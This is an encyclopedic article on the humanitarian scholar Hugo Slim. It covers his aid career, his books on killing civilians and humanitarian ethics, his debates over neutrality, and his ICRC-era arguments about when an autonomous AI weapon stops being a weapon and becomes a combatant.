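# Hugo Slim: career, books and writing on technology in war

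## Career from relief work to the Red Cross and Oxford

Hugo Slim is a British scholar of the ethics of war and of humanitarian aid. Since 1983 he has moved between relief agencies, universities and diplomacy, and he now directs a research institute at the University of Oxford. His main books are *Killing Civilians* (2007), *Humanitarian Ethics* (2015), *Solferino 21* (2022) and *Humanitarianism 2.0* (2024). In 2019, while working for the Red Cross in Geneva, he gave speeches and wrote articles about artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

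Slim's ideas tend to come from his jobs. He wrote about civilians after a decade of aid work in which, as he remembers it, his colleagues hardly used the word "civilian". He wrote about the ethics of aid with funding from the agencies whose dilemmas he was describing. He wrote his articles on AI while in a job where the daily work was persuading governments to obey the laws of war.

### The law and the principles

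The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the laws of war. It goes back to Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who in 1859 found wounded soldiers lying without care on the battlefield of Solferino, in northern Italy. The movement he started also led to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. These treaties are the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, regardless of who was right to start them.

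Three rules of that law come up throughout Slim's work. Distinction means attacking only military targets, which requires telling soldiers who are still fighting apart from civilians and from soldiers who are out of the fight because of wounds, surrender or capture. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible care to spare civilians, such as checking what a building is before attacking it.

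In an interview for Carnegie Council, *Humanitarian Ethics and the Red Cross, with Hugo Slim* (2017), Slim described proportionality as fighting in proportion to the threat, which is looser than the legal rule. He gave the example of an army that takes fire from a couple of windows in one house and responds with jets that flatten the street. That attack would very probably break the legal rule too, but the rule compares civilian harm with military gain, whatever the size of the threat, so a small threat can justify a good deal of force if no civilians are near.

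Aid workers have a separate code, the humanitarian principles, which the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement adopted in 1965:

- Humanity: relieve suffering and respect people.
- Impartiality: help by need alone.
- Neutrality: take no side.
- Independence: stay free of political control.

Slim treats neutrality as a practical tool. Armed groups let aid workers cross a front line when they believe the workers favour nobody, but they are slow to believe it. Slim told a Carnegie Council interviewer that convincing them was a "24/7 job". For the ICRC, independence also means running its own trucks and planes, so that it controls its supplies as far as possible until they are delivered.

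### Aid work, 1983 to 1994

Slim studied theology at St John's College, Oxford, and joined the charity Save the Children UK in 1983, aged 22. Slim (2020), in *Reflections of a humanitarian bureaucrat*, an essay for the ICRC's blog, recalls leaving for Morocco with a suitcase, a typewriter and a guitar. Save the Children then worked out of a former girls' school in south London, with one accountant for all its international operations. The day before Slim left for Sudan in 1985, one of the charity's two medical advisers vaccinated him in a store cupboard. One official, Dorothy Cherry, managed the British government's emergency funding. Managers gave young staff broad objectives, told them to get on with it, and sent field directors round to check. Slim remembers the period fondly but grants that everyone could see the need for more accountability.

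Slim did aid work for Save the Children and the United Nations until 1994, in Morocco, Sudan, Ethiopia and the Palestinian territories. The ICRC's author page, *Hugo Slim*, adds Bangladesh, which fits his own account of working there after the 1991 cyclone. He gave that account in *Views from the Field* (2005), an interview with PRAXIS, a student journal at the Fletcher School in the United States, a few weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami. He said the cyclone killed 150,000 people and the tsunami more than 200,000, but the cyclone drew far less aid. Slim concluded that where aid money goes depends more on politics than on need. Aid budgets follow a "political geography", he said, when they ought to follow a moral one. When the interviewer asked how anyone could measure need fairly across the globe, he admitted that he did not know.

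The clearest link between Slim's fieldwork and his later books is in the same interview. He said that in the mid-1980s aid workers seldom used the word "civilian" when discussing wars and famines. They talked about disease, death and "beneficiaries", and he thought this bureaucratic language hid the fact that somebody had intended the suffering. He blamed the Cold War in part, because most states at the United Nations were backing one side or the other, which made it hard to discuss victims and atrocities there. In his account, the vocabulary changed in the 1990s because of Bosnia and Rwanda. Slim was recalling the 1980s from twenty years later, when he was already lecturing on the killing of civilians, but his account does explain why he came to think the word "civilian" was worth defending.

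### Oxford Brookes and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

In 1994 Slim moved to Oxford Brookes University, which is separate from the University of Oxford, and stayed until 2003. He became Reader in International Humanitarianism (a rank just below professor) and led a master's course in development and humanitarian practice with Nabeel Hamdi, a specialist in housing and urban development. The course won a Queen's Anniversary Prize, a national award for universities and colleges. Brookes also gave Slim a PhD by published work, which is awarded for existing publications instead of a new thesis. He sat on the board of the aid charity Oxfam from October 1998 to October 2004, according to *Hugo John Robertson SLIM*, his entry in the Companies House register of British company directors.

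From 2003 to 2007 Slim was Chief Scholar at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates privately between warring parties. He seems to have spent much of his time there arguing in public. In December 2004 he debated the role of aid with Rony Brauman, a former president of the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF-CRASH's *Hugo Slim*, a page kept by MSF's research centre in Paris, describes their positions as radically different. In February 2005 he lectured at the Fletcher School on "Religiously Killing Civilians". That October he gave two talks to Australian aid agencies in Canberra, which he published as *Idealism and Realism in Humanitarian Action* (Slim, 2005). The talks open with the philosopher Peter Singer's view that ethics is too important to leave to university scholars.

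Slim spoke to PRAXIS about Darfur, the region of Sudan where government forces and militias were then attacking civilians. He welcomed governments' debate over whether the violence amounted to genocide, since ten years earlier diplomats would have muttered about ancient tribal hatreds. But he also saw that legal labels could help the guilty. When a UN commission declined to call the violence genocide, Sudan's foreign minister presented this as an acquittal and avoided the commission's other finding, that there had probably been extensive crimes against humanity. Slim also criticized campaigners. He considered their demand for "robust action" a euphemism for invasion, and thought a Western invasion could have set off a regional war lasting 10 to 15 years.

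He also had little patience with the complaint, common after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, that politics had suddenly entered aid work. In northern Uganda the government had moved people into "protected villages" as part of its war against the Lord's Resistance Army, and aid agencies worked within that plan. Slim said the rebels had no doubt whose side those agencies were on. British and American aid workers were facing an old problem that had become more visible because their own governments were now doing the fighting.

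### From business to the first ELAC fellowship, 2007 to 2015

Most profiles of Slim skip from 2007 to 2011 or 2012, but he spent at least part of that gap in business. Willman reported in *Entrepreneurs make troubled regions their business*, an Irish Times article from about 2008, that Christopher James had recruited Slim and two other directors to a new London company, Corporates for Crisis (CforC). James had left the British intelligence service MI6 to found Hakluyt, which supplies companies with advice and intelligence. The other two recruits were Ed Butler, a brigadier who had commanded British forces in southern Afghanistan, and Sahar Hashemi, who co-founded the Coffee Republic chain.

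CforC offered to help large companies run community projects in poor and war-damaged places instead of just donating to charities. It had two projects under way in Africa and a little over £1 million from two of its investors. Slim joined because he thought companies could be important partners for charities in such places. A strict believer in neutrality and independence might have been uncomfortable with a firm that mixed soldiers, businesspeople and aid workers.

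Slim was still a director of CforC in February 2011, when he gave the talk *Being Humanitarian* at Oxford (Slim, 2011). Companies House also lists him as a director of Malachite Advisors Limited from February 2008 to September 2011. Nothing in the register links Malachite to CforC, though the dates would fit his time there.

Sources differ on when Slim's first fellowship at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) began. MSF-CRASH dates it to 2011 to 2015, while the institute's own profile, ELAC's *Hugo Slim*, dates his research there on humanitarian ethics to 2012 to 2015. Both can be right. Talks in University of Oxford's *Hugo Slim* podcast list show that ELAC introduced him as a Visiting Fellow in February 2011 and still did so on 17 January 2012. Funding for his own project there started on 15 January 2012, and by that autumn he was a Senior Research Fellow. He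 was therefore attached to ELAC by early 2011, and the main research post probably began in 2012.

The project's eight funders included Oxfam, Save the Children, the British Red Cross, Islamic Relief and the Catholic Agency for Overseas Development (CAFOD). University of Oxford's *Dr Hugo Slim awarded Research Funding for ELACs Humanitarian Ethics Project* announced plans for the first major practical text on the ethics of aid agencies, and for training their staff. The text became *Humanitarian Ethics*. Slim therefore wrote about aid agencies' moral choices with money from those agencies, and he had worked for one of the funders and sat on the board of another. These ties gave him access to people who make such choices, but they also give readers some reason to check how critical the book is of the agencies.

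Slim's work with business raises a similar question. In *Business actors in armed conflict*, an article for the ICRC's journal, Slim (2012) urged humanitarians to deal with companies more confidently, and pointed out that Dunant was at Solferino on business, hoping to win a land concession from Napoleon III. He argued that a company in a war can be a victim, a supplier or a peacebuilder as well as a perpetrator. A first-page note discloses that he had advised Rio Tinto, G4S and BP on human rights and conflict. The article discusses Rio Tinto as a company that campaigners regard as exploitative, and G4S as part of the growing private security trade. The disclosure is proper and the article reports the case against such companies, but Slim had been paid by the kind of business he wanted humanitarians to trust more.

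In 2012 Slim co-founded the Oxford Consortium for Human Rights, which brings students, mostly American, to workshops on human rights. In March 2013 he took part in an Oxford event on protecting civilians with Jane Cocking of Oxfam and the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus. One of its themes was the rapid development of robotic weapons, so he was thinking about such machines at least six years before his articles on AI. He also sat on CAFOD's board from January to July 2015, according to Companies House, and joined the ICRC that year.

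### Head of policy at the ICRC, 2015 to 2020

Slim was Head of Policy and Humanitarian Diplomacy at the ICRC. Humanitarian diplomacy is negotiation with states and armed groups to protect people and get aid to them. He told Carnegie Council that he led the part of the organisation that dealt with states every day, at the United Nations and in capitals such as Moscow, Beijing and Addis Ababa. His staff asked for respect for the Geneva Conventions and access to people in need. He also led the policy work on the positions that the ICRC took into these talks. In addition, he coordinated the ICRC's delegation in New York, where it has a permanent observer's seat at the UN. He said he had to prove his neutrality there by his own conduct.

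Slim put the ICRC's staff at 15,000, most of them working in wars in their own countries. According to the ICRC's *Annual Report 2017*, they gave food to 7.8 million people that year and visited 940,326 detainees in 1,437 places of detention. An ICRC diplomat who offends a government puts visits like those at risk. That risk is relevant to what Slim wrote about weapons and armies while he held the post.

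*Reflections of a humanitarian bureaucrat* gives an insider's view, though it is more a complaint about large aid organisations than an account of Slim's duties. World spending on humanitarian aid had grown from under $2 billion a year in the 1980s to $29 billion in 2018, and Slim thought administration had grown too much with it. He borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's idea that charisma declines as bureaucracy grows. In his account, officials work through so many meetings and working groups that they can't call any result their own, and they end the year asking what they have achieved. Decisions come late and are weakened by the need for consensus. He wrote that most leaders can do little but pretend to be changing their organisations more than they are.

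He proposed hiring fewer people, handing more of the work to local organisations and putting young people in the lead, though he allowed that perhaps nothing would help. A reader with experience of the ICRC commented under the essay that it had plenty of new ideas at its lower levels but lacked a way to spread the good ones, and asked how it could do so without "flexing the bureaucratic muscle". That seems to me the better diagnosis for an organisation of 15,000 people.

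### Oxford again, from 2020

Slim was still at the ICRC on 11 February 2020, when he lectured at Georgetown University on aid in the coming decade, according to the introduction to GJIA's *Dr. Hugo Slim on the Changing Landscape of Humanitarian Action*. He left the ICRC later that year. By May 2021 he was back at ELAC for a second fellowship, leading Red Cross-funded research on twenty-first-century warfare and humanitarian response, the subject of *Solferino 21*.

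In July 2021 Slim added a post at the Las Casas Institute for Social Justice. The institute is part of Blackfriars Hall, an Oxford University hall run by Dominican friars, and is named after Bartolomé de las Casas, a sixteenth-century Dominican who campaigned for the rights of indigenous peoples in the Americas. Slim had known the friars since his student days, when they lived across the road from his college. According to Blackfriars Hall's *Hugo Slim to join the Las Casas Institute for Social Justice* (2021), he came to study how religious commitments to social justice help communities live through violence and climate risk. He brought the Oxford Consortium for Human Rights with him. In June 2023 he also became a non-resident fellow of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin.

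Slim is Director of the Las Casas Institute and a Senior Research Fellow, and he keeps his fellowship at ELAC, according to Blackfriars Hall's current profile, *Dr Hugo Slim*. He must have become director between 2025 and early March 2026. The previous director, Richard Finn, stood down in 2025, and GPPi called Slim the institute's director when it interviewed him in March 2026. Zhou (2026) also called him director in *China's aid role growing, Oxford researcher says*, an interview for China Daily that April. Some older profiles give his previous title. GPPi's *Hugo Slim*, for example, lists him as a senior research fellow at Las Casas, which he was in September 2024, when Blackfriars Hall's *Blackfriars Fellow is visiting the USA* (2024) announced a book tour.

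At Las Casas he leads research on humanitarian diplomacy, on war and aid, and on climate and nature. The British Red Cross funds the diplomacy research, and Caritas and Red Cross agencies fund the research on climate and nature. He is also a visiting professor in China, at Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College and at the International Academy of the Red Cross in Suzhou.

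## The civilian and the ethics of aid: Killing Civilians and Humanitarian Ethics

*Killing Civilians* came out in 2007, the year Slim left the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. In it he defends what he calls the civilian ethic, the idea that "mercy, restraint, and protection should have a place in war". The legal rule of distinction now expresses this idea, but Slim thinks the moral sense behind it is much older. In *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review for Ethics & International Affairs, Kinsella (2008) compared Slim with the philosopher Michael Walzer because both assume that people broadly agree on this idea, even if they disagree about other things.

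Slim doesn't expect the agreement to hold once a war starts. According to the publisher's description of *Killing Civilians*, most civilian suffering in war is deliberate, and leaders decide on it in meetings or over mobile phones. Slim sorts the suffering into seven "spheres": direct violence such as killing and wounding, rape and other sexual violence, forced movement, impoverishment, famine, disease, and emotional distress. A count of people shot or bombed would leave out most of this. An army that drives farmers off their land before the harvest can cause poverty, hunger and disease without shooting anyone, and Slim wants readers to see that people are responsible for these harms too.

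The descriptions take up about a third of *Killing Civilians*. Perry (2008), reviewing it for the US Naval War College, found the dispassionate tone remarkable but also disturbing. As the evidence piled up, Perry felt less revulsion than a sense of "not my job", the attitude that lets countries ignore atrocities.

### The reasons leaders give

Slim's main interest is in why people kill civilians. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Book review*, he begins that part of the book by saying that people have reasons for these killings and do not carry them out mindlessly. He calls the systems of thought behind these reasons anti-civilian ideologies.

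Slim arranges leaders' attitudes to killing civilians on a spectrum. At the mild end, leaders regret civilian deaths but regard them as inevitable in any war. At the other end, they reject the civilian ethic altogether and set out to exterminate a people. Others accept the ethic in general but suspend it for the war they are in. They may see no other way to win, or think the enemy's civilians are too involved in the fighting to be spared. The African Arguments review of *Killing Civilians* found this part especially useful, since organising mass violence is an intellectual task as well as a management one.

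If killing depends on reasons, people can argue with those reasons. In a short essay for aid workers, Slim proposed studying "R2K", the reasons to kill, so that people could "argue to protect" a little better. The name plays on "R2P", the usual abbreviation for the doctrine that states have a responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities. He thought the communities concerned would have to win these arguments themselves, because "there is no referee".

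This approach probably works best on leaders who claim to be making an exception, because a general who explains why this war is different has already admitted that there is a rule. It is hard to see how to begin the argument with someone who wants a whole people dead, since they have admitted no such rule.

### Civilians who support the war

Many civilians contribute to the war effort. Farmers feed armies, taxpayers fund them, factory workers make shells and families hide fighters. If civilians deserve protection because they are innocent, a commander can fairly ask how innocent these people are.

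Slim accepts that civilian identity is ambiguous, because people take part in economic, political and military life in ways that don't fit neatly into "civilian" or "combatant". (He later returned to the problem with "digital civilians", who live through their phones.) But he bases the protection of civilians on mercy and compassion, so it doesn't depend on proving that they had no part in the war. *The Entire Range of Misery of Civilians Caught up in War*, written by an epidemiologist for African Arguments, interprets the closing chapter as a call to embrace the civilian ethic while admitting how hard it is to say who is a legitimate target.

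The law reaches a similar result on different grounds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a farmer loses it while laying a mine but not for selling grain to an army. The legal rule has one advantage over Slim's answer because it doesn't depend on how the commander feels. Mercy is hard to demand from someone who believes his own side faces destruction, which is when leaders suspend the rule protecting civilians.

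Kinsella made a related criticism. She admired Slim's willingness to explore why people break the civilian ethic, but she found "we are all the same" too weak a basis for protecting anyone. Slim's own evidence counts against that idea, since he describes many wars in which people decided that the enemy was not the same as them.

She also compared his method with that of Alexander Downes, a political scientist whose book *Targeting Civilians in War* she reviewed alongside Slim's. Downes built a data set of all wars between states from 1816 to 2003, while Slim chose his cases with, in his words, "no particular rationale". Downes found two main causes of violence against civilians: desperation to win and save lives on one's own side in a long war with heavy losses, and the wish to take territory. In his account, leaders start calling the enemy evil or barbarous once the war has become severe,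 whereas Slim thinks such beliefs help to start the brutality.

If Downes is right, arguing against anti-civilian ideologies may come too late to do much good, and keeping wars from becoming desperate would help more. Downes's explanation does overlap with Slim's, because "there is no other way to win" is one of the reasons on Slim's list. Kinsella's complaint that Slim mostly leaves out the type of government seems less serious, since she herself reports Downes's finding that democracies and other states alike harm civilians when they get desperate.

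### How much blame an aid agency bears

Ten years before *Killing Civilians*, Slim (1997) asked in *Doing the Right Thing* how far a relief agency is responsible for harm that others do with its help. Agencies had become caught up in civil wars, and the question was hard to avoid after the Rwandan genocide, when men who had organised the killing controlled the refugee camps in Zaire that agencies were feeding.

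Slim warned that aid workers were using the word "dilemma" too loosely. An agency that calls every hard choice a dilemma can excuse whatever it does. In a real dilemma, every option does serious wrong. Many of the choices that agencies faced were merely difficult. Some options were better than others, and the agencies could have looked for the better ones.

*Humanitarian Ethics* followed in 2015 and is Slim's long treatment of the ethics of aid. He puts humanity and impartiality together as the goal of aid, and classes neutrality and independence as political principles that help aid workers reach it. Two further groups of principles cover how to treat people (participation, empowerment and respect) and how to look after resources (sustainability and accountability). He told Carnegie Council that aid has "a teleology of person, not a teleology of politics", meaning that its purpose is to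 help the person in need rather than to promote peace or democracy, though these may be good things.

Slim grounds the principle of humanity in what he considers a universal ethical instinct, and points to limits on war in the Bible, the Quran and Eastern scriptures. In *Stepping in to help, morally*, a Church Times review, Gill (2015) noted that Slim admits to being a Christian but wrote for aid workers of any religion or none. Appealing to a shared instinct suits those readers, but it is weaker as a proof, because a moral idea can be widespread and still be wrong, and people have found support for killing in the same scriptures. Slim knew that scripture had been used this way, having lectured on "Religiously Killing Civilians" in 2005.

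Impartiality then extends the value of a human life to everybody, but it leaves hard questions open. *An analytical framework for examining the ethical dimensions of innovative humanitarian finance* quotes Slim on the principle and points out, for example, that an agency whose funders pay only for results has a reason to pick the people most likely to do well, who may not be the people in greatest need. Slim had doubts of his own by 2021. In ALNAP's *What's Wrong with Impartiality*, he complained that aid workers talk about the principle as if it were "crystal clear and self-evidently right".

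Because a ranking of principles doesn't settle individual cases, Slim tells aid workers to deliberate. He follows David Hume in thinking that emotion often gives the first moral prompt. If something feels wrong, the worker should take the feeling seriously and then use reason to work out why. At the ICRC he wanted teams to do this together, even at a checkpoint, by asking whether they were being impartial and doing the right thing for the people affected.

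Aid that armed groups steal makes a good test. Suppose an agency sends sacks of grain into a district under a militia's control, and gunmen take a share. In Slim's scheme, the agency's blame depends on its intention, its knowledge, its capacity to act and its efforts at mitigation:

- Intention: the agency meant to feed people and the gunmen meant to rob them, so most of the blame is theirs.
- Knowledge: the agency might not have foreseen the first theft. By the fourth convoy it has no such excuse.
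- Capacity: an agency with its own trucks can follow the grain most of the way. One that has to hire the militia's drivers can do less, and deserves less blame for what it can't prevent.
- Mitigation: it might protest to the commander, change the route, or hand out cooked meals, which are harder to resell than sacks.

An agency can therefore come to share the blame even if its intentions don't change. Good motives won't excuse it if it knows that most of the grain is going to the militia, has other ways to deliver it and doesn't try them.

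Slim told Carnegie Council that agencies sometimes have to accept some loss, because stopping would leave people to die. He ruled out bribes, and he trusted aid workers to sense when theft had got "out of control". That threshold is of little use to someone running a large programme, who may never see the theft. *Dictates of Conscience in the Humanitarian System*, a review essay on Slim's book and one by Liisa Malkki, raises this difficulty. Both writers start from the ethics of the individual, but aid workers often can't assess the consequences of their actions in so large a system.

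Slim was also asked whether aid gives governments an incentive to drive people out, since they know that somebody else will feed the refugees. He agreed, calling it "a huge moral hazard", but said that in a way it was "not our moral problem". In his view, the guilt lies with those who break the law. But by his own tests, an agency that knows about the incentive and could weaken it must bear some of the blame, even if the government bears most of it because of its intention.

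Fiona Terry, a researcher who has written about the ICRC's neutrality in Afghanistan, reviewed the book for the ICRC's journal in the year Slim joined the organisation. Terry (2015), in *Book review*, called his examination of humanitarian ethics "deeply insightful" and praised it for helping people and organisations think through their choices. She cited confidential UN investigations of three Somali aid organisations, which had leaked that January amid reports that millions in aid had gone astray. She also cited Alex de Waal, who argues that relief generally plays only a small part in how people survive famine. If he is right, agencies should be slower to accept theft for the sake of saving lives, because their food may be saving fewer people than they think.

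### The exchange with Rony Brauman

Slim had already debated the purpose of aid more sharply in *Les ONG au cœur de la polémique sur l'humanitaire* (Brauman and Slim, 2004), an exchange in the French newspaper Libération about the independence of aid agencies. At the time, kidnappers and gunmen were attacking aid workers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Slim said that most agencies do much more than deliver relief. They promote girls' education, gender equality and democracy, values they share with the Western governments that fund them. He thought they should admit the connection, and compared them to Harry Potter putting on an invisibility cloak to avoid awkward questions. He made an exception for the ICRC because of its narrow mandate.

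Brauman agreed with the description but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that liberty, equality and security conflict, and that choosing between them is a political decision for the societies concerned, not for foreign charities. He wanted agencies to stick to limited tasks and stop trying to reform other people's way of life. He reminded Slim that the British and French empires had also felt morally superior.

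Slim replied that the West neither owns nor invented democratic values. Over the previous half-century, he said, far more human rights activists had died for them outside Europe than inside it. This answers the charge that the values are foreign, but not Brauman's question about who gave an aid agency the authority to promote them. A local activist has a much better claim to that authority than Oxfam does.

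They also disagreed about whether soldiers should give aid. Slim wanted them to, arguing that anyone should rescue a drowning person and that armies need good people in them. Brauman said that Soviet soldiers had killed a million Afghans while Soviet doctors treated others, and that aid from armies remained a strategy of domination, whatever they called it. He added that agencies' only real protection in the field is being credible and clear about what they do.

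Slim had supported the invasion of Iraq. In December 2004 he told Libération that the 16,000 Iraqi deaths since the invasion gave him the gravest doubts, though he wanted to wait ten years before judging the result. Brauman put the deaths at 100,000. Ten years later, in December 2014, Islamic State had held the Iraqi city of Mosul for six months.

### Whether aid workers must be neutral

Slim's best-known articles on neutrality came out in and after 2020, the year he left the ICRC, but he had made a similar case more than twenty years earlier. In *Relief agencies and moral standing in war*, Slim (1997) held that a range of positions in a conflict is "both inevitable and desirable", provided that each outside agency is open about its own. At the ICRC he defended neutrality as a commitment of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. In August 2020 he argued in The New Humanitarian, a news site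 about aid, that you don't have to be neutral to be a good humanitarian. People still cite the argument, as in the See Change Initiative's *Questioning neutrality*, which describes aid workers accusing their employers of saying too little about Gaza.

Slim wrote the essay *Solidarity, Not Neutrality, Will Characterize Western Aid to Ukraine* (2022) for Ethics & International Affairs two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. He predicted that many Western agencies would side with the Ukrainians and said they would be right to. He added that the Red Cross would "rightly hold their neutral line" and that Western aid should still go to wounded Russian soldiers.

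Slim made the full case that September in the Humanitarian Practice Network paper *Humanitarian resistance*, also published in French as *La résistance humanitaire*. He defines humanitarian resistance as rescue and relief for people suffering under an unjust enemy regime, organised by people who oppose that regime and act without its consent, often in secret. Unlike neutral aid workers, who have to say they have no enemy, resistance humanitarians admit to having one. A writer for Progressive Voice (2023), which campaigns on Myanmar, thanked Slim for coining "resistance humanitarianism". Slim, however, says he first came across "humanitarian resistance" in Khatchig Mouradian's history of the networks that rescued Armenians during the First World War.

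Several of his examples come from the region where he started out. During the Ethiopian civil war of the 1980s, rebel movements in Eritrea and Tigray ran their own relief organisations, which Western charities secretly supplied from Sudan in night convoys. In Ukraine, Slim reports, people set up an estimated 1,700 local aid groups in the first three months of the war.

Slim's legal argument is strong. The Geneva Conventions refer to "impartial" humanitarian bodies but do not require them to be neutral. Armies and governments also have duties to give relief, even though a party to a war can't be neutral in it. Slim is less convincing on the rule that lets a state block relief that would give its enemy a definite military or economic advantage. He thinks this rule would be hard to use against resistance groups because they are usually much weaker than the regime. But the same truckload of food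 may matter more to a weak army than to a strong one. He does accept that money spent on a movement's armed wing is military aid, not humanitarian aid.

Slim's moral claim in 2022 went further than anything he had said in 1997. He called neutral aid morally short-sighted because it attends to suffering but ignores the injustice that causes it. He still considered it admirable, but now ranked it below aid that confronts both. In return, he demanded that resistance groups help their enemies too. Ukrainian groups must treat wounded Russians, and resistance groups in Myanmar must feed the families of the dictatorship's officials. Some people have met this demand, such as the doctors who joined the revolution in Cairo's Tahrir Square and also treated injured police. The security forces still beat some of the doctors.

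He also changed his position on openness, or at least made a large exception to it. In 1997 he wanted outside agencies to be transparent about where they stood, but in 2022 he defended secrecy and lying to tyrants and invaders, and asked donors to be discreet about whom they fund. A resistance group isn't an outside agency, so the old rule may not apply to it. A Western charity that secretly funds one is harder to excuse, especially if it tells the regime it is neutral so it can work elsewhere in the country. Slim recognises that neutral staff could suffer from the confusion.

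This danger is central to the case for neutrality. In *Can humanitarian aid be neutral?*, a 2023 debate with Slim, Mutschler, then head of Action against Hunger Germany, argued that agencies that seem biased can't reach people safely. When the Taliban banned women from aid work in Afghanistan, about 400 of her organisation's roughly 1,000 staff there were women. Women could keep working in medical facilities under special permits, which the Taliban would hardly have given to a declared enemy. Slim answered that many groups work on only one side of a front line and lack the money, time and diplomatic contacts to win the other side's trust.

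Both can be right because they describe different organisations. In the ICRC's *Taking action not sides* (2022), Terry conceded that neutrality resolves none of the dilemmas of aid, but she valued the chance to meet the people giving the orders and hold them to account directly. A group running convoys out of a besieged Ukrainian city has little use for such a meeting, but the family of a Ukrainian soldier in a Russian prison needs someone the Russians will let in.

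## When a weapon becomes a combatant: Slim on AI at the ICRC

Slim was talking about new kinds of warfare before he joined the ICRC. In June 2013, while he was at ELAC, the ICRC interviewed him for a video series on the humanitarian challenges of the century. According to the archive entry for the seven-minute film, ICRC's *In conversation with Dr Hugo Slim* (2013), he discussed neutrality, impartiality, whether to cross a border to reach people when the authorities have refused permission, and the legal and ethical issues that cyber attacks raise. When GJIA, Georgetown University's journal of international affairs, interviewed him in 2020, the interviewer recalled his 2013 suggestion that aid agencies could use drones to assess needs and deliver supplies.

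In January 2018 he spoke about weapons on the ICRC's behalf at the Raisina Dialogue in New Delhi. In the speech, *Conflict, Rights and the Machine*, Slim (2018) counted 90 states with military drones, at least 28 with armed ones and at least nine that had used them. He pointed out that some loitering and sentry weapons were already autonomous, because they could select and attack targets by themselves once someone had switched them on. He said that "the law is addressed to human beings not machines" and asked states to keep human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This control, he said, requires a predictable and reliable weapon, and a human supervisor who can intervene after activating it.

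Slim gave several speeches in 2019 to mark the 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. In *Practising humanity in changing conflict* (Slim, 2019), a lecture in Canberra that May, he listed seven changes in war, including new weapons. He asked whether AI would remain a weapon or become a "non-human combatant" that learned for itself and had "responsibility of its own". Although he had told an audience in Delhi sixteen months earlier that the law is for humans, he left this question open. In the same passage, he repeated that any new weapon must be able to comply with existing law.

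In July he spoke about AI and cyberwarfare at Malaysia's Ministry of Defence, according to MiDAS (2019), the defence institute that organised the talk. On 12 November the Malaysian broadcaster Astro AWANI published his article on the same subject. The article, which may have resulted from that visit, contains his fullest account of how a weapon might become a combatant.

### The sword, the landmine and the loitering munition

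Slim (2019), in *Humanitarian challenges of artificial intelligence and cyber as weapons*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is an object that comes to life only when a human operates it. Slim's model is the sword, which does nothing while the warrior rests.
2. An AI system that goes looking for the enemy, and learns as it goes, may make its own decisions about what to target and when to attack. People may have programmed it to stay within certain limits, but nobody is operating it as a warrior operates a sword.
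3. At some point, therefore, the system stops being a weapon and becomes a non-human combatant.

Slim's last step is to ask when a weapon becomes a combatant. He is definite, though, that in the imaginary case behind this question, a sword that got up and fought by itself would be a combatant and no longer a weapon.

The sword example makes the argument look simpler than it is, because a sword that came to life would both leave the warrior's hand and start choosing whom to fight. Leaving the hand can't matter much, since an arrow in flight is still a weapon because the archer chose the target before letting go. So the argument has to depend on the sword choosing its opponents.

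Landmines are a harder case for Slim. A mine goes off when no human is operating it, perhaps years after soldiers laid it, so by his definition it isn't a weapon. He doesn't call it a combatant either. He groups it with covered pits, as a trap that humans set and that tends to work indiscriminately. That is reasonable, but the law treats mines as weapons, and the label leaves a gap in his argument. If a mine can be neither a weapon nor a combatant, then showing that a learning machine isn't a weapon doesn't show that it is a combatant, since it might be an elaborate trap.

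A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, gave the Israeli-made Harpy as an example when it reported a talk by Slim in February 2020. The Harpy crashes into the sources of enemy radar signals without a direct human command. Unlike a mine, it searches for its target. But it is still closer to a mine than to a weapon that makes its own decisions, because people decided in advance that it would attack radars, and that target type doesn't change in flight.

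Unlike the Harpy, the machine Slim has in mind learns. Suppose a later model updates its criteria for identifying targets as it flies, and after a few hours it attacks a kind of vehicle that nobody told it to attack. The people who launched it didn't choose that target even in general terms, so Slim's question is a serious one in this case. But being unpredictable doesn't make a weapon a combatant. Poison gas is unpredictable too, because it drifts with the wind, and nobody considers it a combatant. In its current statement of position, *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC instead holds that a weapon whose effects the user can't predict or control is indiscriminate by nature, and that states should ban it.

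Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, treats autonomous weapons as both weapons and fighters. Hughes thinks this strains the law, which expects humans to apply the rules and to answer for breaking them. The two labels together describe the Harpy better than either does alone, though they don't settle who is responsible for what the machine does.

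### Autonomy, judgement and speed

Slim calls the loss of human targeting decisions the challenge of autonomy, and adds two more challenges, judgement and speed. On judgement, he asks whether a learning system will keep following the principles of restraint, distinction, precaution and proportionality, even if its programmers build them in at the start, since experience might make it more or less humane.

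In its June 2019 position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC had explained why this is hard to know. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from data, so its developers may not be able to tell what it has learned. The problem gets worse if the system keeps learning after an army deploys it. In a later version for its journal, the ICRC cited researchers who had tricked an image classifier into identifying a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, which is unlike the mistakes soldiers make when they misjudge threats.

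Supporters of autonomous weapons think the machines could still cause less harm to civilians and less suffering overall than people do, and the law essay *Programmed to Obey* (2025) sets out their case. Slim partly agreed in Delhi, saying that humans had violated the laws of war as often as they had respected them and that machines might improve that record in some cases.

A drone doesn't panic or want revenge, so it might spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. But Slim argues in *Killing Civilians* that leaders have reasons for killing civilians and plan much of the killing. A drone would carry out such a plan more dependably than a conscript, who might have second thoughts.

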